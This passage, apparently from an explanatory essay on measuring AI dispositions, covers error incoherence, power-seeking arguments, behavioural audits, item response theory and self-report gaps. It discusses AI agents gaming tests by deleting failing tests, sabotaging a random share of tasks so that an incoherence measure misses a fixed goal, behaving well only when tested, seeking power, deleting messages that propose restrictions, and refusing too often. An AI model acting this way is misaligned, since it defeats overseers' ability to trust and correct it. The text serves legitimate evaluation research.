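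The paper also reports a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. However, the coherence ranking combined two criteria, how well one fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A commenter on RobertM's post notes that a thermostat does better than Google by the first criterion, but this may only mean that Google has more complicated aims.

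### Averaging attempts

Developers can reduce scattered errors by combining several attempts. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If agent B's results could be averaged, combining three attempts would cut its variance from 0.1875 to 0.0625 and its error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5. Larger reasoning budgets also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

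Hägele and colleagues give two reasons for expecting scattered failures in future systems. The first is that small errors may accumulate over a long task, because an agent often can't average over repeated attempts when it can't take back an email or restore a deleted database. The second is that only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed quantity. RobertM answers that the same is true of writing grammatical English, which models do because developers train them to. The argument about accumulation seems stronger, but it applies only to agents that don't notice and correct their mistakes.

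### From errors to goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine a model that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

If capable models' failures are scattered, this is some evidence that the models don't have wrong objectives. A capable agent with a wrong objective would usually take whatever action best served that objective, so it would fail in the same way each time. One game-playing agent, for example, learned to head right instead of going after a coin. The commenter who made this argument nevertheless called the experiments extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems. That seems right, for several reasons.

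Measuring bias requires a known target, which in these experiments was usually an exam answer or a set of unit tests. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception, while one that gives various wrong answers may be guessing. We can't infer much about a model's goals from either pattern. A faulty unit test that rejected correct code would also add to the measured bias.

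Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, so their experiments provide little evidence about what happens when developers reward the wrong thing. They warn that this kind of bias could come to dominate as models improve, and therefore recommend more attention to reward hacking.

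The measure can also be close to 1 when a model has a single wrong goal. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. One of the authors replied that such a model would be much safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and change over time. This doesn't follow, because failures can occur at random and still serve one fixed goal. Suppose an agent sabotages a random 10% of its attempts at every project, always by the same method and for the same purpose. If we score sabotage as 0 and honest work as 1, the error is 0.1, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence is 0.9. If the agent, with the same purpose, instead sabotages every attempt at one project in ten and works honestly on the rest, error-incoherence is 0. The measure shows whether one can predict failures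 from the task, not whether they serve one goal.

An agent can also pursue the same goal by different means. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves are as scattered as possible. Similarly, an agent that wants a passing report might delete a failing test in one attempt and rewrite it in another. Its behaviour looks scattered if we record its edits, but consistent if we record whether the report passed. As with measures of goal-directedness, someone has to choose the right outcome to measure.

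RobertM also complains that the paper rules out by assumption deceptive schemers, models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. The author replies that a schemer would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which the method would count as bias. This is true of a schemer that acts on its goal during the tests, but one that behaves well whenever it might be tested would leave no such errors to analyse.

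Another author conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The author distinguished this from making few errors and from making errors that agree with one another within a single attempt. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that even the narrower concept combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

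### Whether seeking power requires one goal

The consistency of an AI system's goals matters for a well-known argument about catastrophic risk. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. A sufficiently capable agent with a wrong goal would therefore have a reason to acquire them, and to take control from people who might stop it. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims.

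The simplest form of the argument assumes an agent that keeps one goal long enough to complete a plan. Scattered failures might mean that an agent's aims change from one attempt to the next, which would make it hard to carry out a plan across several attempts. But one long attempt might be enough, and error-incoherence doesn't measure consistency within an attempt. Hägele and colleagues analysed separate attempts, so their results don't cover agents that exchange messages and could agree on a common aim.

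Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the more basic objection that reinforcement learning might produce a system driven by many competing heuristics, each active in particular contexts, rather than by one goal. Such a system might never pursue power, or anything else, without limit.

They reply that an AI able to do every kind of intellectual work would surely be able to plan, because planning is much more flexible than fixed heuristics. Training that rewards useful actions could itself produce a network that plans internally. A system that can plan can recognise that power would be useful, even if its behaviour doesn't fit a single utility function. The coding agent, for example, might want to finish today's project and also to please its owner, and see that administrator access would help with both.

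Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that even a system that couldn't plan might seek power, because training selects useful heuristics. This reply is weaker, since training would favour a heuristic such as "get more access" only if getting access had been useful during training, and it's unclear how far the system would apply it beyond similar situations. They concede that systems without a single consistent goal, or with goals limited in time and scope, may be less prone to extreme forms of power-seeking.

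Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts the argument even for agents that do have goals. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would make many agents more likely to achieve their goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The first claim doesn't establish the others, because an agent normally has several goals. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that an AI system would take over has to show that its other goals would not restrain it.

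Some researchers have tried to make the argument more rigorous with mathematics. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most reward functions, in a certain sense, favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign the values 1 to 4 to these states in every possible order, the off state has the highest value in a quarter of the orders, and staying on is best in the rest.

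Thorstad objects that this argument relies on counting possible rewards, which doesn't show which ones training will produce. He also imagines replacing the off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there were twelve of these, the highest of the fifteen values would fall on one of them in 80% of the orders, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep. If one replies that a sensible agent would see little difference between the twelve states, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent wants, which also weakens the original conclusion about staying on.

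Thorstad's evidence that language models have restraining values is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model recognises the competing considerations, but the question was hypothetical, and models' decisions often depart from the principles they state.

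The two papers also disagree about whether people would seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, whereas Thorstad thinks most would find the prospect unappealing. Neither view requires people to have a single goal. Whether an agent would take power when doing so is easy and safe depends on how strongly its other values restrain it. Developers can test this restraint on a small scale, for example by leaving the coding agent a password that would speed up its work but that its owner has told it not to use.

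## How batteries of behavioural tests are built and scored

Giving an agent access to a password it is forbidden to use tests one tendency in one situation. To describe a system by its dispositions, evaluators need many such tests and a way to turn the results into scores that still mean the same thing when the questions change.

### From written questions to automated audits

Researchers used to write most of these tests by hand. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write them. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* presented 154 of the resulting sets of questions. A typical item gives a model a statement, such as one expressing a wish for more influence, and asks whether the model would say it. The score is the percentage of answers that fit the trait being tested. Such questions are easy to produce, but the answers are self-reports, and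 a model may not act as it says it would.

Published questions also become less useful over time, because they may end up in models' training data and developers may train models to score better on them. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, who work for the company Evolutionairy AI, warn in *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) that a model can learn to sound humble while remaining a poor judge of how sure it should be. They recommend tests that generate new scenarios and adapt to the model's answers.

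Automated behavioural audits generally use one language model to test another. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's method, an investigator model runs 2,300 sessions with the target model, based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions written by people. The investigator writes the target's system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. It can also write the opening of the target's reply, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A separate judge model then scores the target on about 30 dimensions of behaviour.

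Suppose a scenario description has a coding agent find a failing test an hour before a deadline. The investigator might invent an impatient manager and a test report with one failure. If the agent repairs the code honestly, the investigator can go back and make the repair harder. The judge reads the whole conversation and might give the agent a low score for deception and a high one for cutting corners.

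Because the investigator keeps trying, these scores are closer to a measure of how easily someone can bring out a behaviour, and they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The audit also runs only about two sessions per scenario on average. If a scenario would lead the target to lie in 30% of sessions, neither of two sessions would contain a lie 49% of the time.

The judge can also make mistakes. If it comes from the same family of models as the target, it may make the same errors. For example, a judge that classifies flattery as politeness won't mark it down. Evaluators can check for this by having people score a sample of the same conversations.

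### What a system card reports

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) summarises the results of such tests by comparing the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on many separate behaviours.

| Behaviour | Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Harmless answers to single requests | Slightly less often, mainly because of requests about illegal substances |
| Long conversations about biological weapons | Better |
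| Long conversations about surveillance and influence operations | Worse |
| Child safety and mental health | Comparable |
| Election integrity | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |
| Even-handedness on political topics | Slightly better |

Whether Opus 5.5 behaves better than Opus 5 depends on how much weight one gives to each row of these results, and customers could reasonably weight the rows differently.

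Scores depend partly on what testers count as the system. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, it left out the additional safeguards used in its products, so the results describe the model's own tendencies better than they describe the behaviour customers will see. To find out how well the model could run a covert influence campaign in a simulation, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training. The test was meant to measure a capability, and the ordinary model might have done badly because it was unwilling.

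In the agent tests, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and refused malicious requests less often. Both results could come from one general willingness to help. They also show why a refusal rate is hard to interpret by itself, since a model can refuse too much or too little.

The audit is only one source of evidence about dispositions. In a card from May 2026, Anthropic also drew on informal reports from the model's early users, automated monitoring of its use inside the company, and a review of its training data. The alignment assessment in another card opens with rare but highly capable reckless actions, which an average over thousands of sessions could easily hide.

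The list of behaviours grows as models do new kinds of work. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a test of whether the model tends to publish harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers download other people's code. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about biological risk without making clear what result would have changed its decision. He was writing about capabilities, but a profile of dispositions has the same problem unless the developer says in advance which scores would be unacceptable.

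### The European list of propensities

Regulators also influence what developers measure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. This chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to consider a list of possible sources of large-scale risk, including ten propensities:

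- "misalignment with human intent"
- "misalignment with human values", such as a disregard for fundamental rights
- using capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive people
- a tendency to "hallucinate", spread misinformation or hide where information came from
- "discriminatory bias"
- "lack of performance reliability"
- "lawlessness", meaning too little regard for the duties the law would place on a person in the same position, or for the interests it protects
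- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, or "power-seeking"
- "colluding" with other AI models or systems
- "mis-coordination or conflict" with them

A separate list of 14 capabilities includes the ability to deceive. The tendency to deceive is listed among the propensities, so a developer has to consider both.

Some entries are much easier to test for than others. The chapter defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", and an evaluator can look for this without knowing what the model intended. "Misalignment with human intent" doesn't specify any behaviour or situation, so two developers could test for it in entirely different ways. Unreliable performance seems closer to a lack of capability than to a tendency.

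The entry on goals makes pursuing a goal one of ten propensities, so a developer can record that a model persistently pursues some goal without claiming that the goal explains its other behaviour.

### Item response theory

A percentage score depends on which questions the evaluator happened to ask. Psychologists who design exams address this with item response theory, which separates the person taking the test from the questions, or items. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker succeeds on an item is

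P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which determines how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger test-takers.

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. With a discrimination (a) of 1, a system with an ability of 1 succeeds on 73% of items with a difficulty of 0, 50% of items with a difficulty of 1, and 27% of items with a difficulty of 2. Harder items would therefore lower its percentage score, but its estimated ability should stay the same. With a discrimination of 3, the probability of success rises from 5% when ability is one unit below the item's difficulty to 95% when it is one unit above.

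Psychologists usually estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together from many people's answers, so an item counts as difficult if few people answer it correctly. AI evaluators can instead have a language model judge each item's difficulty using a written scale, or rubric. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain, a system's estimated ability then doesn't depend on which other systems took the test. One set of rubrics, DeLeAn, covers 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Its developers used it to annotate 16,108 items from existing benchmarks, producing a battery called ADeLe.

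The formula suits capabilities because more ability never makes success less likely. A better programmer should be at least as likely to repair a bug as a worse one.

Dispositions often don't work this way. In the earlier choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, over-cautious and reckless systems both miss the best option, the chance of $30. If θ measures caution, the formula makes success more likely as θ rises, so it wrongly predicts that the most cautious system will almost certainly choose correctly. Reversing the scale produces the same error for the most reckless system.

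### The two-sided model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues solve this by giving each item a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. A system is likely to succeed if its disposition θ lies between them. The simplest formula multiplies two curves, one that rises around the lower limit and one that falls around the upper limit:

P = σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

This product is flawed because its highest value depends on how far apart the limits are. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that is biased towards red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot contains $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias leads to a mistake. If the blue pot contains $200, only a strong bias does. The range of acceptable dispositions is narrower in the $101 case, but an unbiased system should get both right. Under the simple product, a system whose disposition is exactly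 midway between limits of 0 and 1 would succeed only 39% of the time when a is 1.

One could divide the product by its highest value, so that it always reaches 1. But a system at either limit of the same item would then succeed 94% of the time, and the limits would no longer mark the points where success becomes doubtful. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore also make the curves steeper for narrow items. With r as half the distance between the limits, the full model is

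P = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

The factor A makes the probability exactly 1 midway between the two limits. The adjusted slope a′ keeps the probability close to 0.5 at the limits themselves, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that when a is 1, the probability at the limits is always between 0.5 and 0.57. If one limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary one for capabilities.

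They give the choice between the three sums of money limits of −3 and 1, on a scale where positive numbers mean caution. With a = 1, the calculation is:

- r = (1 − (−3)) / 2 = 2
- a′ = 1 + e^0.5 − 1 = 1.65
- A = 1 / σ(3.30)² = 1.075

The middle of the range is −1, so a system with θ = −1 always succeeds. For a more cautious system with θ = 2,

P = 1.075 × σ(1.65 × 5) × σ(1.65 × (−1)) = 1.075 × 1.00 × 0.16 = 0.17

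An unbiased system (θ = 0) succeeds 90% of the time, and one at the upper limit (θ = 1) succeeds 54% of the time. The curve is symmetrical, so a very reckless system (θ = −4) also has a 17% chance of success.

### Estimating a disposition from answers

In practice, the evaluator knows the answers and the limits of each item but not θ. She can estimate it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, this is the value that maximises

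Σ [ y log P(θ) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(θ)) ]

over all the items. A computer finds it by searching, since no formula gives the answer directly.

If a system fails the item with limits −3 and 1, values of −4 and 2 explain the failure equally well, because the method records only that the answer was wrong. Another of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' items, to which a language model assigned limits of −1 and 3, can separate the two. In it, a researcher may apply for a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. The first option is best, and only a risk-seeking system would prefer the gamble. No attitude to risk would justify choosing the $400, so that option catches systems that answer at random.

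If the system passes this item, the evaluator can multiply the two probabilities for each candidate value of θ, again with a = 1.

| θ | Chance of failing the first item | Chance of passing the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The best estimate is about 2, so the system is probably too cautious. An evaluator who looked at which wrong option the system chose could have learned this from the first item alone, so scoring answers only as right or wrong loses useful information.

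A simpler way to estimate θ is to find the point on the scale where the items whose range includes it have the highest success rate. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on simulated answers from a system whose true θ was −1.5. It gave −1.09, while maximum likelihood gave −1.51. The simpler method was off because the items were not evenly spread around the true value.

Maximum likelihood also gives no best estimate if a system fails every item, because the answers become more probable the further θ moves beyond the end of the scale. Something similar may have happened when Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told OpenAI's o1 to be as reluctant as possible to answer outside its knowledge. Their estimate was −13.68 on a scale from −3 to 3, with a standard error of 393.

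### Four dispositions in twelve models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four dispositions: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They used 1,412 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that wrong answers should reflect a bias more than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 used a rubric for each disposition to set the limits of every question.

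Ten of the twelve models were open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen and Nemotron families and a family of smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other two were GPT-4o and o1. All twelve are well behind today's strongest systems. Each model answered the questions without a system prompt, and then with seven system prompts that told it to have a bias between −3 and +3.

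In most cases, the estimated disposition closely followed the prompt, with a correlation of at least 0.9, but for extraversion the correlation was 0.60 for GPT-4o and only 0.12 for Nemotron. Without a prompt, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 was extremely inclined to take risks, at −2.79, while the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was cautious, at 1.10.

The default estimates are less certain than those for strongly prompted models. Without a prompt, GPT-4o's estimated risk aversion was −1.34, but the measure of fit was only −0.03. A fit of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the estimate explains nothing. Under the most extreme prompts in either direction, the fit was 0.66 and 0.83. A model with no strong bias should pass nearly every item, so its few failures may have other causes. The estimate of −1.34 therefore does not show that GPT-4o likes taking risks.

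Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then asked whether dispositions help predict success on other questions. They trained one statistical classifier to predict which questions each model would get right, using the 18 capability demands of each question, and a second that also received ratings of how far the question called on particular dispositions. They scored each classifier by how often it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

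Adding ultracrepidarianism typically improved this figure by 0.02 or 0.03 on 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the text provided. With a neutral prompt, for example, the models' average rose from 0.673 to 0.689. This was a favourable case, because a model that answers regardless will get the unanswerable questions wrong.

A harder test used six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, that weren't designed around dispositions. When the classifier had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, ratings for three dispositions improved the figure by only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. When the classifier was tested on a benchmark it hadn't been trained on, the ratings improved the figure by 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models.

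So adding dispositions to capabilities improves prediction, but not by much on exam-like questions. The classifiers received ratings of the questions, not estimates of the models' θ, so part of the gain could come from the ratings capturing some other feature that makes a question hard. A stronger test would estimate θ for a new model and use it to predict that model's answers elsewhere.

### Whether the disposition belongs to the prompt

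Someone could object that a disposition produced by a system prompt belongs to the prompt and not to the model. On this view, a model that avoids risk because it was instructed to doesn't show that it is cautious, just as an actor doesn't show that he is mean by playing a miser.

The prompt for a strong aversion to risk came close to telling the model how to answer the questions. It instructed the model to take the safer option unless the other offered a massive advantage, for example more than twice the expected value. A high correlation between the prompt and the estimated disposition therefore shows that most models follow instructions and that the measurement detects a bias someone has deliberately introduced, but not that it would detect a bias that came from training.

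A system prompt is one of the conditions under which a model shows its dispositions, and how the model's behaviour changes from one prompt to another is a fact about the model. If the behaviour came entirely from the prompt, every model would behave the same way under the same prompt. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told their models to have a strong preference for risk (level −2), the estimated level was −1.94 for GPT-4o and −1.46 for Nemotron, but only −0.35 for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and −0.06 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

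This reply seems right, but it means a profile needs a score for each of several prompts. Two models could both score 0 for caution without a prompt, even if one stays near 0 under every prompt and the other ranges from −3 to 3.

An empty system prompt is just another test condition, and one that few commercial products use, so removing the prompt doesn't reveal the model's true character. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied when models take actions that nobody has authorised, such as deleting messages that propose restricting the AI. Stronger incentives made these actions more common on average, but changing or clarifying the model's instructions had an effect of comparable size. A figure for unauthorised actions therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the instructions. Under the European Commission's Code, "model elicitation" includes work to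 bring out the full range of a model's propensities, so a developer can't report only how the model behaves by default.

It can still be hard to tell why a model resists a prompt. Llama 3.2 remained reluctant to speak beyond its knowledge even when Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told it to. They note that it may have had a real tendency to resist, or may have been too weak to follow the instructions.

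### A battery of 28 dispositions

Four dispositions are too few for a general profile. In October 2026, several of the same researchers released a larger collection, which Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, describe. It has 28 dispositions in five clusters:

- Survival has two: risk aversion and temporal discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it.
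- Needs has four: intrinsic motivation and the needs for affiliation, achievement and power.
- Personality has the "Big Five" traits of human psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.
- Influence has seven, including altruism, competitiveness, narcissism and ultracrepidarianism.
- Values has ten, such as tradition, security and benevolence.

Experts wrote a rubric for each disposition, with examples for levels from −3 to 3. GPT-4o then wrote 8,376 items, set in high-risk contexts such as cybersecurity and financial advice. Each item has one option that serves the stated aim, one that expresses the bias and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. In an item on cooperativeness, for example, a programmer could use the team's existing login module or insist on writing a new one alone, which would delay the project.

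GPT-4o wrote each item to separate two neighbouring levels. For example, if an item separates −3 from −2, a system at −3 should give the biased answer and any system from −2 to 3 should give the right one, so the intended interval is −2 to 3. GPT-5.1 then estimated the interval from each item and its rubric, without seeing the intended one. Excluding two unusable replies, its estimate matched the intended interval exactly for 30.5% of items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%.

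The 83.2% figure needs to be read against a high baseline, because there were only six intended intervals, each equally common. A rater that always answered "−2 to 2", without reading anything, would be within one level on four of the six, or 67% of items. The best constant answer would match exactly on 17%. GPT-5.1 clearly did better than a constant answer, but it used a rubric that the model that wrote the items had also used, and both models come from OpenAI.

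Agreement was poorest for the shortest intervals. When the intended interval ended at 0, GPT-5.1's interval matched it exactly less than 9% of the time, because GPT-5.1 tended to extend it past 0. The exact match rate also varied by disposition, and was 62.1% for cooperativeness and 6.2% for psychopathy. Some of the small disagreements may come from the rubrics. The cooperativeness rubric is unclear about whether a system exactly at an item's limit passes or fails, which could easily shift an interval by one level.

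This agreement check shows only how consistently two language models read the same scale and, as Romero and colleagues point out, does not estimate any system's disposition. To place a system on the scale, an evaluator has to give the system the items and estimate θ from its answers. Romero and colleagues leave it to later experiments to test whether the resulting scores explain or predict anything.

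The design also makes little use of the two-sided model. All six intended intervals extend to one end of the scale, so each item can detect either too much of a disposition or too little, but not both. For such items, the ordinary formula for capabilities would work nearly as well if the evaluator reversed the scale where necessary. The two-sided model matters more for items that a system can fail at either extreme, such as the choice between the three sums of money.

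### Factor analysis

Some of the 28 dispositions sound much alike. For example, the battery includes needs for power and achievement, and also power and achievement as values. Psychologists distinguish these needs from these values in people, but Romero and colleagues say nobody has shown that the distinction holds for AI systems.

Factor analysis is a standard way to investigate this. It starts from the correlations between scores and looks for a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for them. Suppose an evaluator gives four tests to a large number of models and finds these correlations:

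| | Flattery | Over-promising | Giving in to pressure | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Over-promising | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Giving in to pressure | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1 |

Models that flatter also tend to over-promise and give in to pressure, but flattery has almost nothing to do with taking risks. The simplest explanation uses one factor F:

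score on test i = λ_i × F + a part specific to test i

The number λ_i, called a loading, shows how strongly the test reflects the factor. If the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, and the specific parts are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. This makes it possible to work backwards from the table. The square of the loading for flattery must be

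0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for over-promising, 0.7 for giving in to pressure and 0.1 for risk-taking.

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. This share is 81% for flattery, 1% for risk-taking, and about half for the four tests together. The evaluator could therefore replace the first three scores with one without losing much information, and report risk-taking separately.

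Calling this factor "eagerness to please" would be an interpretation. The same correlations might arise because some developers trained their models on more flattering text, which also happened to contain more promises.

With several factors, different sets of loadings can reproduce exactly the same correlations, just as a north-south grid and a diagonal grid can both give the position of every house on a map. Researchers usually choose the set that is easiest to interpret, so two teams with the same data may end up with different lists of underlying traits.

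The analysis also needs many systems. If two scores are unrelated, their correlation across 12 models will be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in ten. A battery of 28 dispositions has 378 pairs, so about 37 of them would look strongly related by chance if all the dispositions were unrelated. Eleven factors are always enough to reproduce the correlations among any number of scores from 12 models, so 12 models could never show that all 28 dispositions were distinct. Adding many versions of the same few models would help less than it seems, because related models tend to behave alike.

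Ordinary factor analysis assumes straight-line relationships, which causes problems for items that models at both extremes of a trait fail. If five models have caution levels of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and only the middle three pass an item, the correlation between caution and success is 0, even though caution determines which models pass. Evaluators can avoid this by first estimating each model's θ and then analysing the correlations between those estimates.

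## Whether measured dispositions predict behaviour

A profile of dispositions is useful only if it predicts what a model will do outside the test. Ratings of dispositions have so far improved predictions of exam answers on new benchmarks only slightly. Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people since the 1960s.

### The person–situation debate

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared people's scores on personality traits with their behaviour in particular situations. The correlations were rarely above 0.3. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that, of two people picked at random, the one who scores higher for honesty will act more honestly on a given occasion about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated to behaviour.

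Seymour Epstein and others replied that one act is a poor measure of a person, just as one question is a poor exam. If each act has a correlation of r with a trait, and the acts have nothing else in common, the average of k acts has a correlation of

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r²)

For r = 0.3 and 25 acts, this is 0.84, so of two people, the one with the higher score would have the higher average about 82% of the time.

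An average rate helps a developer who wants to know how often a model will lie across millions of conversations, but not the owner of a coding agent who needs to know whether the agent will delete a particular database tonight. The average also applies only to a mix of situations similar to the one in which it was measured.

In another reply, in 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that people are consistent in how they respond to particular situations, and called these patterns if–then profiles. At a children's summer camp, for instance, two children could have the same average level of aggression, but one might regularly become aggressive when other children approached him and the other when adults told him off.

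Suppose half the tasks in a test have a deadline, and two coding agents each cut corners in 12% of all the tasks. The first does so at the same rate with or without a deadline. The second does so in 24% of tasks with a deadline and never otherwise. A customer whose tasks all have deadlines should expect twice as much corner-cutting from the second agent, although both have the same score.

Unlike psychologists studying people, evaluators can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, erasing its memory after each attempt, so they can directly measure how often it behaves a certain way. Even so, many researchers have started with the easier method of asking the model about itself.

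### Reliable answers that don't predict behaviour

In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 18 models and collected more than half a million answers. According to Contreras's summary in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the largest instruction-trained models' scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established measures of the same traits. Telling a model to adopt a personality also changed the text it then wrote. But the same instruction shaped both the scores and the text, so this doesn't show that the scores predict what a model does without such an instruction.

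*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk-taking test, a model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and decided how many to turn over. In the sycophancy test, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

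Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with 50% by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, comparing runs with different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds. They tested, for example, whether GPT-4o takes more risks in runs where it rates itself as more extraverted. Small differences between runs may be mostly noise, and they don't show whether models that rate themselves as more extraverted than others also take more risks. Questionnaires designed for humans may also measure the wrong traits.

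Contreras dealt with both problems by comparing 25 models with one another and writing 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, each in a fresh conversation. Factor analysis produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The two halves of the data gave almost the same factors, and answers to the items within each factor were highly consistent, with a reliability of at least 0.93 out of 1.

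For comparison, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five traits. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and these ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). By the arithmetic used above for people, if one model reports more of a trait than another, human raters would agree that it shows more about 53% of the time.

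Reliability is the degree to which a measure agrees with itself. It limits how far two measures can agree with each other:

largest possible correlation = √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62 and the self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable, so their correlation could have reached 0.78, but it was −0.14. Self-reports can be repeatable without predicting behaviour. A model trained to call itself cautious will do so in all 30 runs, however it responds when someone asks for risky advice. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

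The 30 repetitions also showed only that models answered one kind of question consistently. When Contreras tested the same tendencies with short four-option scenarios, the new ranking of models was almost unrelated to the old one (average correlation of −0.07).

Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and human ratings. But with 25 models, the interval for this figure includes zero, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). Three language-model judges rated the same replies, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human ones. The replies therefore differed visibly between models, and the self-reports did not reflect most of these differences. The 20 requests may still have given the models too little opportunity to show some traits. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*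 (2026) likewise found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly, even in scenarios written from the questionnaire's statements.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

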